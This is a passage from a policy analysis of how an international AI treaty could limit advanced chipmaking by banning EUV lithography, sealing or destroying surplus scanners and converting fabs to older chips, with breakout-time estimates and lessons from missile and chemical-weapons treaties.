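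In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed a separate EUV light source with an output of 15 watts. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) gives an estimate of three to five years until mass production. Experts interviewed in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can build a viable EUV scanner within a decade, and see the publicity partly as an attempt to get export controls lifted.

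The AI Futures Project reaches a similar date from ASML's history. China's prototype resembles machines that ASML had in 2006 or 2008, and TSMC first used EUV for commercial 5 nm chips in 2020, 12 to 14 years later. If China takes as long, counting from 2025, it would reach commercial production between 2037 and 2039. The forecasters call this a starting point. China can skip ASML's dead ends, hire its former engineers and use AI to speed up research, but its suppliers have less experience than ASML's did. The forecasters consider the effect of AI a large uncertainty. Given how fast AI research tools improved in 2026, China may well reach commercial production before the late 2030s.

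A treaty should also avoid defining the banned machine by ASML's design. Companies and universities in the United States and China are working on EUV light from particle accelerators, and an American start-up, Substrate, is trying to build scanners that use X-rays. A ban on "extreme ultraviolet" lithography would not cover X-ray scanners. Negotiators could instead ban any tool that prints lines closer together than, say, 70 nm in a single exposure, whatever radiation it uses.

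### Who would bear the cost

Diplomats can state a ceiling on chip generation in one sentence, and inspectors can check it without learning a company's yields or customer orders. EUV scanners are few and very large, and so far all have come from one factory, whose records could give inspectors a complete initial list. Governments also wouldn't have to argue over a yearly quota.

These limits would make civilian electronics much worse. Under an EUV ban, the best phones would use chips similar to Huawei's Kirin 9030, which SMIC makes on its N+3 process. Ahmad and Wagner compare its performance to that of leading Android phones from three years earlier. Apple's small power-saving core is 20% faster than the Kirin's main core at integer arithmetic and draws 1 watt instead of 4.5. Apple's better design explains some of that gap, but phones and laptops from every maker would lose battery life or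 speed. A 28 nm limit would return them to the chip technology of the early 2010s.

An EUV ban would also affect countries very unevenly. Taiwan, South Korea and the United States would have to give up working EUV fabs worth many billions of dollars, while China would lose only a prototype. SMIC would go from several years behind TSMC to roughly level with it. The United States, which could veto the ban under the MIRI draft, would be unlikely to accept it unless China gave up something comparable, such as part of its stock of immersion scanners. China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, by the AI Futures Project's count, so it has plenty to offer in exchange.

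## Moving surplus tools to sealed storage

A cap on tools or a ban on EUV lithography leaves a fab with machines it is no longer allowed to use. Under a sealed-storage rule, crews move those machines into storage, where inspectors monitor them with seals and cameras. The owner keeps the equipment, but a state that breaks out must first return it to a fab and get it working.

The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues has no rule for moving surplus tools to sealed storage. Under Article VI, inspectors would oversee the closure or conversion of a chip plant, and monitoring would end once they were satisfied. A storage rule would have to extend monitoring to the tools after they left the building, or inspectors could lose track of a closed plant's scanners.

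### Which tools are surplus

A tool is surplus if the fab can make its permitted output without it. For EUV scanners, the number needed is:

**Scanners needed = permitted wafers a month × EUV layers per wafer ÷ exposures per scanner a month**

The result is rounded up. Permitted output has to include all chips, not only accelerators, because a fab that is allowed to fill its spare capacity with phone chips has no surplus scanners.

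Suppose the reference fab has six EUV scanners and the treaty halves its output to 10,000 wafers a month. At 14 EUV layers per wafer, the fab needs 140,000 exposures a month. That takes two scanners at ASML's rated speed, three at Patel's estimate and six at Chen's. An owner who argued for the slowest figure could therefore keep every machine. Inspectors should measure the scanners' speed in the fab itself, and check older production records in case the owner slows the machines for the test.

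Owners will also want a spare EUV scanner. SemiWiki put their availability at a little under 90% in 2022, so a fab with only one would lose about a tenth of its working time. But a second installed scanner doubles the fab's capacity after breakout. Negotiators could instead allow the fab a stock of spare modules, which would shorten repairs without adding a complete machine.

A typical Intel fab contains about 1,200 advanced tools, according to Intel. Crating hundreds of them would cost a lot and add little delay, because the tool that takes longest to return determines the delay. The rule should concentrate on machines that are few and hard to buy elsewhere. EUV scanners come first, along with the resist tracks that coat and develop wafers beside them. Only Tokyo Electron makes tracks for EUV, according to *Is Intel Shipping Tools Out Of US Fabs* (Patel, 2022). Where a fab has several scanner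 models, the fastest should go into storage first. An ASML roadmap in *The High NA EUV exposure tool* (van Schoot, Lok and colleagues, 2023) lists throughputs from 112 wafers an hour for an early production model to 220 for the NXE:3800E.

Storing half the scanners barely slows a breakout to 100,000 accelerators. With three of its six scanners left, the reference fab can still process about 10,500 wafers a month at Patel's speed. The 2,800 wafers needed take eight days instead of four, in a breakout that lasts 25 weeks. A breakout to a million accelerators takes 35 weeks instead of 30. Even with one scanner left, the smaller breakout takes only 27 weeks. The delay becomes large when the last scanner is stored too, because the state then has to bring one back before it can finish any 5 nm wafer.

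### Taking a scanner out

Commercial movers already have a standard procedure, which Compound Semiconductor's *Productively Managing Equipment Relocations* (2016) describes:

1. Engineers "fingerprint" the tool. They record how well it works, save its last qualification results and copy its software.
2. They shut it down, flush out gases and liquids, and remove chemical hazards. The industry has a guideline for this, SEMI S12, which the decontamination firm BELFOR helped to write.
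3. They disconnect the tool from power, gas, water and exhaust, and cap the lines.
4. They label, wrap and pack the loose parts, then crate the main body for transport.

Under a treaty, inspectors would watch the packing, seal each crate before it left the cleanroom and travel with the shipment.

Moving an EUV scanner is a very large job. In March 2022 Intel moved one from Oregon to Fab 34, its new plant in Ireland. The machine filled four Boeing 747 cargo planes and then more than 35 trucks, according to Engineers Ireland. It has 100,000 parts, occupies four levels of the building and needs about 700 utility connections.

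TSMC probably has around 200 EUV scanners, according to an estimate in Tom's Hardware, and ASML expects to make about 65 standard ones in 2026. If crews could dismantle scanners only as fast as they install new ones, emptying TSMC's fabs would take about three years. Dismantling should be faster, but a treaty would still need a phase-in period.

Careful removal also makes the tools easier to reinstall. Engineers can use the fingerprint to see how a machine performed when it was healthy, and the labels to see where each part goes. When one chipmaker moved more than 70 tools from Israel to Singapore, the movers deliberately used the same people at both sites. A treaty could require foreign crews to remove the tools and inspectors to hold the records. That would help a little, though an owner could copy the records beforehand.

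### Putting it back

Before reinstalling a scanner, engineers must prepare its bay. Intel spent 18 months getting Fab 34 ready, much of it designing and constructing a new building with a ceiling 10 feet higher than usual to fit cranes. Preparing specifically for the scanner's arrival took about 20,000 hours of work, which 100 people could do in five weeks. Stripping the pipes and cables out of an empty bay would therefore add perhaps a month to breakout, or less if the state prepared the bay while other crews fetched the crates. Removing the built-in cranes might add more.

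Crews then assemble and connect the modules and pump the air out. The light source makes EUV light by hitting droplets of molten tin with a laser, and engineers must align that light into the scanner and calibrate the machine, according to ASML's job description *System Install Engineer*. The customer checks speed and overlay under realistic conditions in a formal acceptance test. For one recent model, the targets were 175 wafers an hour and an overlay of 0.7 nm, according to van Gerven (2025), *Intel completes acceptance testing of ASML’s EXE:5200B high-NA EUV scanner*.

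The scanner also has to work with the rest of the line. At Fab 34, Intel tested the line in segments and compared the results with those from Oregon before sending qualification wafers through the whole process. A state in a hurry could test the line with its first AI wafers and risk having to scrap them.

### How long the return takes

The fastest documented installation is at Rapidus, a Japanese start-up. Its first EUV scanner arrived in December 2024 and exposed a wafer on 1 April 2025, according to TrendForce. Rapidus's chief executive, Atsuyoshi Koike, said nobody had done this within three months before. The company had prototype chips in July, seven months after delivery, but Bloomberg's *Japan Inches Toward AI Goals With Rapidus’ First Chip Prototype* (2025) notes that Koike did not disclose how many worked. Rapidus was also developing a new 2 nm process and commissioning more than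 200 tools, a count it gave in Heise's *Chip manufacturer Rapidus presents its first 2-nanometer wafer*. A state returning to its own 5 nm process would avoid most of that work.

Intel's Irish scanner is closer to the storage case because it was a used machine that crews had taken apart, but it took much longer to bring into use. It first produced EUV light in December 2022, nine months after it arrived (The Irish Times' *Intel reaches milestone at Fab 34 facility in Kildare* (2022)). Silicon Republic's *Intel’s €17bn Leixlip facility hits chip production milestone* (2023) reports that the fab began its first complete run of qualification wafers in August 2023. Intel (2023) announced high-volume production on 29 September, 18 months after the scanner arrived. Wafers started in August would hardly have been finished by then, so the announcement probably marks the start of a ramp. This case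 is at the upper end of the range because Intel was equipping a whole new fab at the same time.

Larger "high-NA" scanners, which print still finer patterns, fall in between. Tom's Hardware's *Intel shares biggest unboxing video ever* forecast that 250 engineers would take six months to install the first one in Oregon. They finished in just under five but still had to calibrate it, according to Braun's *High-NA-EUV facility set up in 5 months*. ASML had shipped its first production model by late July 2025 (van Gerven, 2025, *ASML ships first high-NA EUV production scanner*), and Intel completed acceptance testing on one in December. Installing and testing it therefore probably took about five months at most.

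Moving a whole fab has taken more than a year. Texas Instruments bought the tools of a bankrupt memory plant in Virginia and began moving them into an empty Texas fab in October 2009. It planned to have output by the end of 2010 (Semiconductor Digest, 2009). An SK hynix subsidiary sold 1,206 tools in South Korea to its joint venture in Wuxi, China (Yole Group's *SK Hynix begins to transfer 200B won worth of equipment to China*). SemiMedia reports that tools were going into the Wuxi plant in December 2019, and the move was still unfinished more than a year later, past its planned February completion (Evertiq's *SK hynix System IC relocation to China is still ongoing*). However, commercial firms rarely have a reason to pay for maximum speed, and TSMC needed only eight months to install 1,300 tools at Fab 18.

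These cases support a rough estimate for a scanner that returns to its old bay:

| Step | Fast (weeks) | Middle (weeks) | Slow (weeks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break seals, transport, unpack | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Reassemble to first exposure | 13 | 17 | 22 |
| Calibrate and match to the line | 3 | 7 | 14 |
| **Total** | **17** | **26** | **40** |

Storage adds about six months to breakout, with a range of four to nine. Rapidus and Intel both had help from ASML, which sent more than 100 people to Ireland for one scanner. ASML would presumably refuse to help a state that had broken the treaty. A state with well-trained engineers of its own might still manage in about six months, but one that had always relied on ASML could take more than nine.

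The next table applies the middle estimate to the reference fab, at Patel's scanner speed. It assumes that the state reinstalls all the stored scanners at the same time and keeps using any that were never removed.

| EUV scanners left in the fab | Weeks to 100,000 accelerators | Weeks to 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Six | 25 | 30 |
| Three | 25 | 35 |
| One | 27 | 51 |
| None | 51 | 56 |

Removing the last scanner adds 24 weeks to a breakout to 100,000 accelerators but only five weeks to a breakout to a million. With one scanner left, the state would finish three-quarters of the wafers for a million accelerators while it waited for the other five scanners. With none left, the four-to-nine-month range gives a breakout time of 42 to 65 weeks for 100,000 accelerators and 47 to 70 weeks for a million. The state could recover a few weeks by starting wafers early and holding them at the first EUV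 layer.

The long delay also depends on the state having no other way to make good chips. If it has a working 7 nm process on immersion scanners, it can make the equivalent of 100,000 H100s in about 31 weeks without using the stored EUV scanners. A storage rule that aims for a one-year delay therefore has to cover most immersion scanners too. A fab with that many scanners in storage can no longer make modern phone chips, so full storage makes sense only for a fab that is closing or converting to older products.

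### Where to keep the tools

Leaving a tool switched off in its bay adds very little delay. Texas Instruments did this for commercial reasons when it bought more than 100 additional tools for its Texas fab. It moved them in immediately so they would be ready when demand rose, according to Reliable Plant's *Texas Instruments further increases Analog production capacity*.

A sealed warehouse at the fab is the cheapest real storage. Tools kept there avoid damage on the road, and the owner can replace a broken machine quickly. But after the state expels the inspectors, crews can move crates from the warehouse to the cleanroom without leaving the site. A depot elsewhere in the country adds only days of transport, since scanners can be flown, as Intel's was across the Atlantic. The depot's main benefit is warning, because moving each scanner takes 35 truckloads on public roads, which are hard to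 hide from satellites.

If the tools are stored in a third state, the owner's government can't simply take them back. As long as the host refuses to release them, that government has to buy or build replacements, much as it would if the tools had been destroyed. If the MIRI draft's rule on transfers of chipmaking equipment also covered returns from storage, either the United States or China could block a return.

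For the same reason, owners would doubt that they would get their machines back. Finding a host would also be difficult. The Netherlands has ASML's engineers, but China would hardly regard it as neutral because the Dutch government restricts scanner sales to Chinese firms. Any host could also study the machines or let somebody steal parts. Chinese engineers built their EUV prototype partly from salvaged components, so a warehouse of intact scanners would be a valuable target.

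### Whole tools or one module

Inspectors could instead leave the scanner in its bay and store one part it can't work without. Van Schoot and colleagues explain that ASML's high-NA scanners have four main modules, for the mask, the optics, the wafer and the light source, which engineers can test separately.

The projection optics, the mirrors that focus the pattern onto the wafer, are the best candidate. Carl Zeiss SMT is ASML's only supplier and can build the optical columns at just two sites, both in Germany, according to Tom's Hardware's *Zeiss expands German site that caps ASML's EUV scanner output*. Van Gerven (2026) writes in *Zeiss dismisses bottleneck concerns* that the mirrors take months to make and that production is hard to scale up. The light source is a weaker choice, at least against China, which has already made EUV light but is struggling to match Zeiss's mirrors.

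Optics are also far easier to ship. A high-NA set weighs about 12 tons, roughly seven times as much as a standard set. A standard set therefore weighs under two tons, and one truck could carry several.

The drawback of storing only modules is that a state could reinstall one sooner than a whole scanner. The frame, pipes and light source would still be in place, and ASML designed its high-NA machines so that engineers can swap individual mirror modules and get the machine running again quickly. A reasonable guess is that returning a module to service would take one to three months, compared with four to nine for a whole scanner. Modules are therefore better stored in a third state, where the delay comes from the host refusing to release them. If the store is in the owner's own country, negotiators should insist on whole tools.

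Inspectors would have to take the same module from every scanner. If they took the optics from one machine and the light source from another, engineers could build a working scanner from the remaining parts.

### Seals, counts and replacements

Verification starts with an inventory. Inspectors record the serial numbers of each scanner and its main modules, and check them against ASML's factory and service records. They need the module numbers because an owner could otherwise hand over a complete-looking scanner with worn-out optics and keep the good set.

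A high-NA scanner fills 250 crates, so a large store might hold thousands of crates. Each crate gets a numbered seal, and cameras cover the doors. Electronic seals like those used in Iran can report a break immediately. The MIRI draft provides for tamper-proof cameras and resident inspectors at data centers, and the same measures would work in a warehouse.

Inspectors should also weigh crates and open a random sample, since an intact seal doesn't prove that the right part went in. If an owner has replaced the contents of 10% of the crates, opening 30 at random gives about a 96% chance of finding at least one of those crates. But if the owner has removed only the optics, a random sample could easily miss the affected crates, so inspectors should check every optics crate.

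A replacement rule like the one for Iran's centrifuges would let the owner replace an installed tool from storage only after inspectors had confirmed that it had failed. The owner would then have to scrap the broken tool under supervision, and could import no new scanner while a usable one remained in storage. The number of stored tools would fall over the years, reducing the potential speed of a breakout.

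Scanners seldom fail as a whole, so fabs would mostly withdraw modules from storage. This helps the treaty, because a stored scanner stripped of its optics can't return to service without another set. Replacements should be the same model or a slower one, so that a fab can't use a breakdown to upgrade.

### Maintenance, secrets and compensation

Scanners need more careful storage than centrifuges, which could sit in a hall for years and still be useful. Import Export Services, a British moving firm, reports keeping sensitive chip tools at 18–23°C and 30–50% humidity in a nitrogen atmosphere (*A Successful Cleanroom Expansion for Plessey*, 2026). Those tools were stored only briefly between delivery and installation, whereas a treaty might keep tools in storage for a decade. Nikon's *Refurbished Equipment* warns that poor storage of used scanners can delay production, though Nikon sells refurbished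 machines and has an interest in raising this concern.

Poor storage would lengthen breakout, but nobody could calculate by how much. Rivals might assume that the tools still worked while the owner complained that the treaty was ruining them. The parties would do better to agree on a maintenance schedule in advance. Inspectors would break the seals, watch the technicians work and reseal the crates. ASML already relocates and refurbishes scanners for customers, so its staff could do the maintenance. The schedule should preserve the parts without letting anyone assemble or calibrate the machine, because either step would complete some of the state's preparation for breakout.

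Trade secrets are easier to protect in storage than in a running fab. Most of the sensitive information is in a tool's software, including settings for particular products. The owner could keep an encrypted copy and erase the original before packing, while inspectors checked only serial numbers, weights and seals. The owner would still have the settings it needed to restart, but its engineers would probably have kept them anyway.

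Ownership is a bigger obstacle. Iran's government owned its centrifuges, but most advanced chip tools belong to companies with shareholders and lenders. Scher and colleagues note that the Fifth Amendment allows the US government to take private property for public purposes if it pays compensation. They are discussing AI chips, but the same principle would apply to scanners. Replacing TSMC's 200 or so EUV scanners at $200 million each would cost about $40 billion, and the company would lose far more in sales.

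Used prices could give a much lower figure. Texas Instruments paid only $172 million for the tools of an entire bankrupt fab, and a scanner that nobody is allowed to run has almost no market value. Negotiators would have to agree on a basis for payment before any tools were moved. Governments could pay owners a yearly rent, which would be cheaper at first but would leave companies lobbying to get their tools back. Buying the tools outright would cost more at the start, but governments could later agree to destroy them without another dispute over compensation.

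## Destroying or permanently disabling surplus tools

Crews could return a stored scanner to service in about six months. If the owner has to destroy the scanner instead of storing it, a state that breaks out must buy or build a replacement, which could take years if the state can't buy from ASML.

### What makes damage permanent

For a treaty's purposes, damage is permanent if repairing the tool would take as long as replacing it. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles (the INF Treaty) set a similar standard. Its *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Elimination of the Missile Systems*, available online from the Federation of American Scientists, lists "to preclude the possibility of restoration" as one of the aims of its rules.

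When crews disable a scanner, the choice of part matters more than the amount of damage. If they destroy the part that takes longest to make, the state has to wait for another one whether it repairs the scanner or orders a new one. A scanner that has lost only a part sold by several companies could be running again within weeks.

Owners can get around the rule by keeping spare modules. An owner with a second set of optics in a warehouse could install it in one to three months, according to the estimate used for stored modules. The treaty therefore has to count spare modules, including those in ASML's service depots, and require owners to destroy the surplus.

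### Which parts of a scanner to destroy

The projection optics are the best part to destroy or disable. A standard set for an EUV machine has about 20,000 parts, according to Zeiss. In World of Photonics' *Hitting a golf ball on the moon*, a Zeiss manager says that one latest-generation mirror takes more than a year to make. Robots polish it, and ion beams correct its outer layer. The mirrors are also hard to measure, and Tom's Hardware reports that Zeiss checks its high-NA mirrors in a purpose-built vacuum chamber of 5 by 10 metres. A state without such equipment might polish a mirror but couldn't tell whether it was good enough.

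According to the blog longform.social, Zeiss, ASML's only optics supplier, also makes the illuminator, which shapes the light before it reaches the mask. The illuminator should therefore be destroyed along with the projection optics. Crews would have to break the mirrors' glass, because a mirror maker might be able to strip a scratched reflective coating and apply a new one.

The light source is a good second target for most states. Its laser hits droplets of tin 50,000 times a second, and Zeiss describes the laser as ten times more powerful than those that cut steel. It comes from Trumpf, another German company, which heise online's *Lithography systems* names alongside Zeiss as a supplier on which ASML's output depends. China would lose less because it already has weak light sources of its own.

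The wafer stage, which moves the wafer under the optics, has to position it to within a fraction of a nanometre. Any company that builds immersion scanners already makes a similar stage, so Chinese engineers would have a starting point, although an EUV stage also has to work in a vacuum. Control electronics are the worst target because a state could buy or design replacement circuit boards, and the owner probably has copies of the software.

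DUV scanners use lenses instead of mirrors, and crews could destroy the lenses in the same way. ASML says Zeiss has supplied the optics for every ASML system since the late 1980s, but the delay would be shorter than for mirrors because Nikon also makes immersion scanners and a Chinese company has begun making them.

### Etching, deposition and inspection tools

Destroying other tools gains less time. *ASML Says Its Customers Want More Machines Than It Can Build* (Ehsan, 2026) lists Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA as selling into the same factory expansion as ASML. These three American companies are among the main suppliers of etching, deposition and inspection tools, so the United States could replace its own tools fairly easily. China's toolmakers are already strong in etching and deposition. The rule would mainly delay states that have large fabs but import most of these tools.

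Etching and deposition tools are also easy to repair. Parts of their vacuum chambers wear out, so fabs keep spares and routinely install them. Crews would have to cut up the chamber and frame to disable a tool permanently, and they would have to do this for hundreds of tools.

Inspection tools are more like scanners, because they depend on precise optics and detectors that few firms can make. But a fab can process wafers without most of them. Its engineers would struggle to find the cause of defects, so yields would fall. Lower yields would cause little delay if the state wants 100,000 accelerators, but months of delay if it wants a million.

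### Lessons from missile treaties

The INF Treaty and the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) set out destruction procedures step by step. Under the INF protocol, an inspector from the other side identified and counted the items immediately before work began, looking inside missile canisters if necessary. Each country chose its own equipment, but the protocol specified the required result. Crews had to cut a launcher's chassis "at a location that is not an assembly joint", because mechanics can bolt a vehicle back together at its joints. They crushed or flattened the front sections of missiles. Inspectors watched continuously while missile stages burned, and afterwards both sides confirmed in writing the type and number of items destroyed.

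FAS's *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Conversion or Elimination of the Items* contains START's rules. For mobile missiles, inspectors read each missile's unique identifier. A silo continued to count as holding a missile until crews had destroyed the silo to a set depth by excavation or explosion. Bomber wreckage normally stayed in the open for 90 days so that satellites could photograph it.

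*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* reports no known major failures in the strongest inspection systems, including those of the INF Treaty and START. The United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 missiles under the INF Treaty by 1991, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Destroying or disabling TSMC's roughly 200 EUV scanners would be a much smaller job.

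A treaty on chip tools would be making a mistake if it copied the INF Treaty rule that let each country remove a missile's warhead and guidance parts before destroying the rest. A scanner's optics are its most valuable part, so an owner with the same right would keep them and crush an almost worthless frame. Satellite photographs would be little help, because they could show a crushed scanner in a yard but not whether its mirrors had been inside.

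### Adapting Article V, paragraph 7

The MIRI draft has a destruction procedure for AI chips but not for chipmaking tools. Under Article V, paragraph 7, a broken or surplus AI chip counts as working until the Coalition Technical Body has coordinated certification of its destruction. Owners may not destroy chips without oversight, presumably because a state could otherwise hide chips and report them destroyed. Owners must also use an approved method, record the result in a certificate and get permission before salvaging or reselling any component. The draft leaves the technical details to an annex.

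Extending the paragraph to tools would take little drafting. The agreement already defines "AI chip manufacturing equipment" to include lithography, deposition, etching, measurement, test and advanced-packaging tools. For an EUV scanner, the procedure might run as follows:

1. The owner gives 30 days' notice, the period that the INF Treaty set for destroying training missiles, and lists the serial numbers of the scanner's main modules.
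2. Inspectors watch the scanner expose a test wafer, then seal the optics inside it. This shows that the owner has not already swapped in a worn-out set.
3. Crews drain the tin and gases and open the machine. Inspectors check the serial numbers against ASML's and Zeiss's records.
4. Crews break every mirror and cut through the stage and frame away from their joints.
5. Inspectors weigh and photograph the pieces, and both sides sign the certificate. Only then does the scanner leave the state's count.

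Dismantling a tool gives the owner's engineers a chance to measure parts they would normally never see. The INF protocol dealt with a similar problem by forbidding either side to fit instruments to missile stages it was burning. For lithography scanners, Zeiss staff could remove and break the mirrors while everyone else watched from a distance.

A state might also claim that a fire had destroyed a scanner it had hidden. The INF Treaty required notice within 48 hours of any accidental loss. A chip treaty should also keep the scanner in the count until inspectors find the remains of its optics.

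### Salvage and second-hand tools

Owners will want to recover something from a machine that cost $200 million. Inspectors could release pumps, cables, steel and ordinary computers without much risk, but they should not release mirrors, lasers, stages or position sensors, because a fab could collect these as spares and eventually assemble an uncounted scanner. START similarly let owners use a missile truck for other work once crews had removed its launching gear and shortened its chassis.

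An owner might prefer to sell a whole scanner. ASML sold eight used systems and 113 new ones in the third quarter of 2026, according to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026). A sale abroad costs the owner far less than destruction and lengthens the selling country's breakout time just as much, but it shortens the buying country's. Negotiators could allow a sale if the buyer destroys a scanner that is at least as fast.

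The used market also weakens the case for destroying immersion scanners. As long as similar machines are on sale, a state can replace a destroyed scanner without waiting for the manufacturer. The MIRI draft's presumption against selling chipmaking tools to non-members would help only if every country with a large stock of used scanners had joined the treaty.

### How much longer replacement takes

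Evertiq reports that ASML plans to raise its capacity for standard EUV and immersion scanners by 30% in 2027 and is seeking more than another 30% in 2028, but still expects to fall short of demand in both years. Some customers have asked about orders for 2029 and 2030, though Ehsan notes that these are not yet firm. A new customer at the end of 2026 might therefore wait two years or more. Prices are also rising, and ASML's executives said in July that they had room to increase them (Hsiao (2026), in *ASML signals pricing power and a two-year capacity sprint*).

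A favoured customer could get a scanner much sooner. ASML is cutting the time it takes to build one from about 22 weeks to 15 or 16, according to Tom's Hardware. If Zeiss had no finished optics, making the mirrors might add as much as a year. The manager's figure of more than a year probably refers to the larger high-NA mirrors, so standard ones may take less time.

The next table adds these delays to the 26 weeks allowed earlier for transport, installation and calibration, and then to the reference fab's 25 weeks. It assumes no EUV scanner remains in the fab.

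| Where the scanner comes from | Weeks until it works | Weeks to 100,000 accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed storage in the same country | 26 | 51 |
| ASML, with optics ready and no queue | 42 | 67 |
| ASML, with mirrors still to make | Up to 94 | Up to 119 |
| ASML, with a two-year queue | 130 | 155 |

If a supplier is willing to sell replacements, destroying tools delays breakout by four months to two years more than storing them does. The two-year figure is the least reliable because it depends on the queue for new scanners. That queue exists because chipmakers are expanding for AI, and a treaty that made them scrap scanners would also end most of their orders. ASML might then have spare machines, or it might have closed production lines that would be slow to restart.

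If ASML refuses to sell, the state needs its own industry to make EUV machines. The forecasts given earlier imply that this would take China roughly four to thirteen years from late 2026. A country with no EUV program would need longer. Zeiss shipped its first EUV optical system to ASML in December 2005, according to Laser Focus World's *Carl Zeiss ships first EUV optical system* (2005), and TSMC first used EUV in 5 nm production more than 14 years later. The rest of the machine also requires a large supply base, and ASML's *2025 Annual Report* lists 5,100 suppliers.

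As with storage, little of this delay matters if the fab still has a working 7 nm line with immersion scanners.

### Whether destruction is worth the cost

Destroying equipment still protects other states after a treaty collapses. The INF Treaty lapsed in August 2019, six months after the United States gave notice, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019). The United States and Russia could not bring back the missiles they had destroyed, whereas Iran reinstalled centrifuges from storage. The two countries could still build new missiles, however, and the United States accused Russia of having already done so. The case for destruction is stronger for lithography scanners than for missiles because so few countries have any prospect of making them.

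Replacing TSMC's scanners would cost about $40 billion, nearly three times the $13.8 billion that Tom's Hardware says ASML earned from EUV systems in 2025. But much of the owner's loss would come from lost chip sales, which storing the scanners would also cause. The extra cost of destroying them is what they would be worth if the treaty ended. After five years, they might still be worth a good part of their price. Scher and colleagues expect their halt could last decades, and by then most of the machines would be obsolete.

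Governments might also end the treaty by agreement, for instance if researchers found a way to build advanced AI safely, and fabs would need their scanners back. If ASML raised its output of standard EUV scanners by 30% in each of the next two years, from about 65 in 2026, it would build just under 200 in 2027 and 2028 combined, and TSMC alone would need all of them. Without stored scanners, phone and computer makers would wait years for chips they could otherwise have had within a year.

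The worst political problem is that destruction favours whoever can rebuild first. If the treaty collapsed, countries that the Dutch government was willing to supply could have new scanners in less than a year, while China would have to wait for its own industry to build them. China would therefore have good reason to reject the rule or to speed up its EUV project before signing. Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, on the other hand, would worry about scrapping working machines while a Chinese scanner came closer to production.

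Negotiators could reduce both fears by extending inspections to the toolmakers. Inspectors would count finished scanners and spare optics at ASML, Zeiss and their Chinese rivals, and the treaty would limit how many each company could hold. The treaty would also have to address research on chipmaking tools. Article VIII of the MIRI draft restricts "advancements in the fabrication of AI-relevant chips" but doesn't mention the tools that make them. If the restriction doesn't cover tools, a member could scrap its imported scanners under inspection and develop its own while the treaty was in force.

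## Converting fabs to monitored production of older chips

A fab whose advanced tools have been stored or scrapped still has a cleanroom, hundreds of other machines and a trained workforce. The owner could close it or convert it to make mature-node chips (28 nm or larger) under inspection. How much a conversion lengthens breakout depends on which tools are removed and which older process the fab adopts.

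### What changes inside the fab

The EUV scanners and their resist tracks are removed first. Transistors at 28 nm are flat, so the owner can skip the steps that form upright fins. The wires are also far enough apart for the remaining scanners to print most layers in one exposure, so the owner no longer needs the deposition and etching tools used only for multi-patterning. The furnaces, ion implanters, cleaning and polishing machines, and most of the etching tools stay.

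A fab converted to 28 nm production also keeps some immersion scanners, because the finest layers of a 28 nm chip need them. At 65 nm, DUV scanners without the water layer can print every layer, so a treaty that required conversion to 65 nm could remove every immersion scanner from the fab.

Process type matters as well as node. Foundries tune each process for a particular kind of chip. The OECD points out that a power-management chip designed for one 40 nm process can't simply move to another tuned for radio chips. The oldest nodes suit the widest range of products. Tower Semiconductor, an Israeli foundry, offers seven types of process at 180 nm but only three at 45 nm. A converted fab could make microcontrollers for cars, power-management chips for factory equipment, or image sensors. Making the silicon-carbide chips used in electric cars would be hard, because makers of those chips are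 only now moving from 150 mm to 200 mm wafers, and advanced fabs are built for 300 mm.

Chipmakers have changed a fab's product many times. Intel announced in October 2015 that it would switch its fab in Dalian, China, from older logic chips to flash memory, and production began in mid-2016. Texas Instruments bought a memory fab in Utah from Micron in October 2021 and was making its own analog and embedded chips there by the end of 2022. Both companies installed new tools and introduced a process the fab had not used before, and the conversions took between nine and 14 months.

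Conversion would cost the owner most of its revenue. If a 5 nm wafer sells for $17,000 and a 28 nm wafer for $3,000, close to estimates published in 2020, the reference fab's yearly sales would fall from about $4.1 billion to $720 million. Older chips need roughly half as many masked layers, so the remaining tools might process twice as many wafers, but sales would still be only about a third of their previous level.

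Prices of older chips would probably fall if many fabs converted at once. TSMC's planned 3 nm and 2 nm capacity alone is about 270,000 wafers a month, and the OECD notes that governments and companies already worry about a glut of older chips. Car makers would welcome the extra supply, but existing producers of older chips, including China's foundries, would lose business.

### Changing the fab back

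To return to 5 nm, the fab's staff have to bring back the missing tools, restore the old settings on the others, and run test wafers through the whole sequence. The next table allows 12 weeks for restoring and testing the line, with seven to rush one batch through and five to correct the faults it reveals. It allows four weeks to restart scanners left idle in their bays, and uses the earlier estimates for stored and replacement scanners. The 12-week and four-week figures are guesses, since no state has done this.

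| Where the EUV scanners are | Weeks until the 5 nm line works | Weeks to 100,000 accelerators | Weeks to 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle in their bays | 16 | 41 | 46 |
| Sealed storage in the same country | 38 | 63 | 68 |
| Destroyed, ASML sells new ones at once | 54 | 79 | 84 |
| Destroyed, two-year queue at ASML | 142 | 167 | 172 |

Intel and Texas Instruments took at least about as long as the 38 weeks in the second row, and neither was returning to a process it already knew.

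A state that wanted chips quickly might return to a 7 nm process instead of 5 nm, if the fab had run one before and kept its immersion scanners and multi-patterning tools. If restoring the line took 12 weeks, the state would have the equivalent of 100,000 H100s in about 43 weeks.

The state might break out even faster by making accelerators on the 28 nm process that the converted fab already runs. If it has a design ready and can package nearly a million accelerators, conversion to 28 nm logic chips delays a small breakout by only about three weeks, as a 28 nm ceiling would, even if crews destroy every EUV scanner.

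Conversion to 65 nm largely removes this shortcut. Squaring the ratio of the node names, which is a crude measure, suggests that a 65 nm accelerator would have less than a fifth as many transistors as a 28 nm one. The state would need over five million accelerators to match 100,000 H100s, and about a year to make them. Few states could package or power that many. If the fab had been converted to make power or radio chips, the state would also have to set up a logic process first. Negotiators who want conversion to delay even a small breakout should insist on one of these older or more specialised processes.

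### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has the most detailed rules for converting weapons plants to civilian work. Members normally had to destroy a production plant's equipment and buildings. Article V lets a member convert a plant instead only in exceptional cases, and the converted plant must be no easier to turn into a weapons plant than an ordinary civilian factory is.

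The OPCW's *Destruction of Chemical Weapons Production Facilities and Its Verification* gives the procedure:

1. The state explains why it needs the plant. It lists the equipment it will keep and destroy, and shows how it will avoid keeping weapons capacity on standby.
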